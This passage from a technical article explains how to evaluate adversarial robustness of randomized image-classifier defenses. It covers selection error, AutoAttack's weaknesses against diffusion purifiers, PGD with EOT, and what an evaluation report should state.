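However, part of the 15-point gap comes from different starting accuracies rather than from scoring. Accuracy without an attack was 87.5% in the original report and 93.3% in Du and colleagues' new test. The attack lowered accuracy by 41 points in the original report and 32 in the new test, so about 9 points of the gap remain after allowing for the different starting accuracies.

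### How selection rewards luck

An attack on a deterministic network can stop at the first wrong label, because the label won't change. On a stochastic classifier, the first wrong label may be due to chance. Suppose the defense labels an image correctly in 95% of draws and the attack has no effect. If the attack checks one draw after each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one wrong label is 99.4%.

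A wrong label on one random draw can distort the measured robust accuracy in either direction. If the evaluator counts that label as a successful attack, robust accuracy will be far too low. If the attack stops there and the evaluator rescores the image on fresh draws, robust accuracy will be too high, because the attack stopped before finding a good perturbation. Du and colleagues plotted the loss for one image and found that it was much lower at the first wrong label than later in the attack, and that it leveled off after about 20 steps.

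Keeping the highest-loss image also favors images with lucky draws, as shown earlier, and so does choosing by measured accuracy. If the defense labels each of three candidates correctly in 60% of draws, and we test each on 20 draws, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 51%.

So the attack should run to its full length, choose among candidate images using one set of random draws, and get its final score from another set. Keeping the last image removes the need to choose. The choice seems to have mattered little in Du and colleagues' tests of PGD and APGD, probably because both attacks averaged 20 draws per step and the researchers rescored all the images.

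### Why AutoAttack can mislead

AutoAttack's standard mode runs four attacks in turn, one of which uses no gradients. Researchers designed it for deterministic classifiers, where it is usually a strong test. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues ran it with 10 draws per step on their tuned random-transformation defenses:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack, standard mode | 61.1% | 85.5% |
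| EOT on the mean loss | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Purpose-built attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

AutoAttack's random mode did even worse on Imagenette, leaving 88.6%. It has no gradient-free attack to fall back on when the gradients are poor.

Selection error explains part of the weakness. When Sitawarin and colleagues counted any wrong label during standard AutoAttack as a success, robust accuracy on Imagenette was 77.3%, almost 12 points below the accuracy without an attack. On fresh draws, the drop was under 4 points, so most of AutoAttack's apparent successes were due to chance. AutoAttack's search was also weak, since even 77.3% is higher than the accuracy on fresh draws under the simple EOT attack.

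Liu and colleagues traced the selection problem to AutoAttack's code, which accepts an adversarial image after one wrong label. They changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. For DiffPure, robust accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.3%, almost the same as the 56.0% under PGD with 20 steps and 10 draws per step. For two other purifiers, robust accuracy fell by 10 to 11 points, to slightly below the PGD results. The corrected AutoAttack took nearly 25 hours on one purifier, about five times as long as PGD.

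In 2023, Lee and Kim had already found AutoAttack weaker than PGD against purifiers. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 46.8% robust accuracy under PGD and 63.6% under AutoAttack's random mode. For ADP, an older purifier, the figures were 33.5% and 59.5%. The gap between the attacks grew as the purifier added more noise. Both attacks used 20 draws per step, but PGD took 200 steps and AutoAttack took 100, so PGD's extra steps may account for some of the difference. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers.

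The correction doesn't seem to have reached AutoAttack's official code quickly. One of the researchers behind it, posting on GitHub as LYMDLUT (2024), asked the maintainers to review it in March 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code in August 2025 was still at the version that Liu and colleagues describe as flawed.

According to a copy of AutoAttack's documentation that Ecosyste.ms stored in June 2026, the package has included automatic checks since 2021 for cases where its standard mode may be unsuitable. When it detects a randomized defense, it prints a warning and suggests the random mode, but given the results above, following that advice isn't enough.

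RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses that uses AutoAttack, avoids the problem by excluding stochastic classifiers. The paper *RobustBench* (2020) ruled them out because they often prevent standard attacks from succeeding, and the project's documentation, in a June 2026 copy from Ecosyste.ms, still requires a fully deterministic forward pass. An AutoAttack score for a stochastic classifier is therefore not comparable with RobustBench's scores. Lucas and colleagues go further and recommend that defenders avoid randomness where possible, partly because deterministic defenses are easier to evaluate.

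Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate the work of adapting an attack to a particular defense. They start with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and add complexity only when it fails, since failures of a simple attack are easier to diagnose. For a stochastic classifier, that means starting with PGD and EOT and using AutoAttack as an extra test.

### What to report

To let others compare attacks at equal compute, an evaluation should state:

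- **The defense's decision rule:** the number of draws per prediction, how the defense combines them, and whether one wrong label counts as a successful attack.
- **The objective:** which outputs or losses the attack averages, and which loss it uses.
- **The backward pass:** exact or approximate, with the number of purification steps in the attack and in the defense, and the result of the finite-difference check.
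- **The attack settings:** steps, draws per step, restarts, step size, momentum, and any reuse of draws.
- **The compute per image:** total gradient computations, extra forward passes for choosing an image, network calls per gradient computation, and running time on named hardware.
- **The choice of final image:** last, highest-loss or first misclassified, and how many draws decided it.
- **The final score:** the number of fresh draws and test images, accuracy without an attack on the same images, and separate error estimates for the choice of images and the random draws.
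- **The effect of more compute:** robust accuracy as steps and draws increase separately, including runs that brought no improvement.
- **The saved adversarial images:** with the code and random seeds, so that others can rescore them without repeating the attack.
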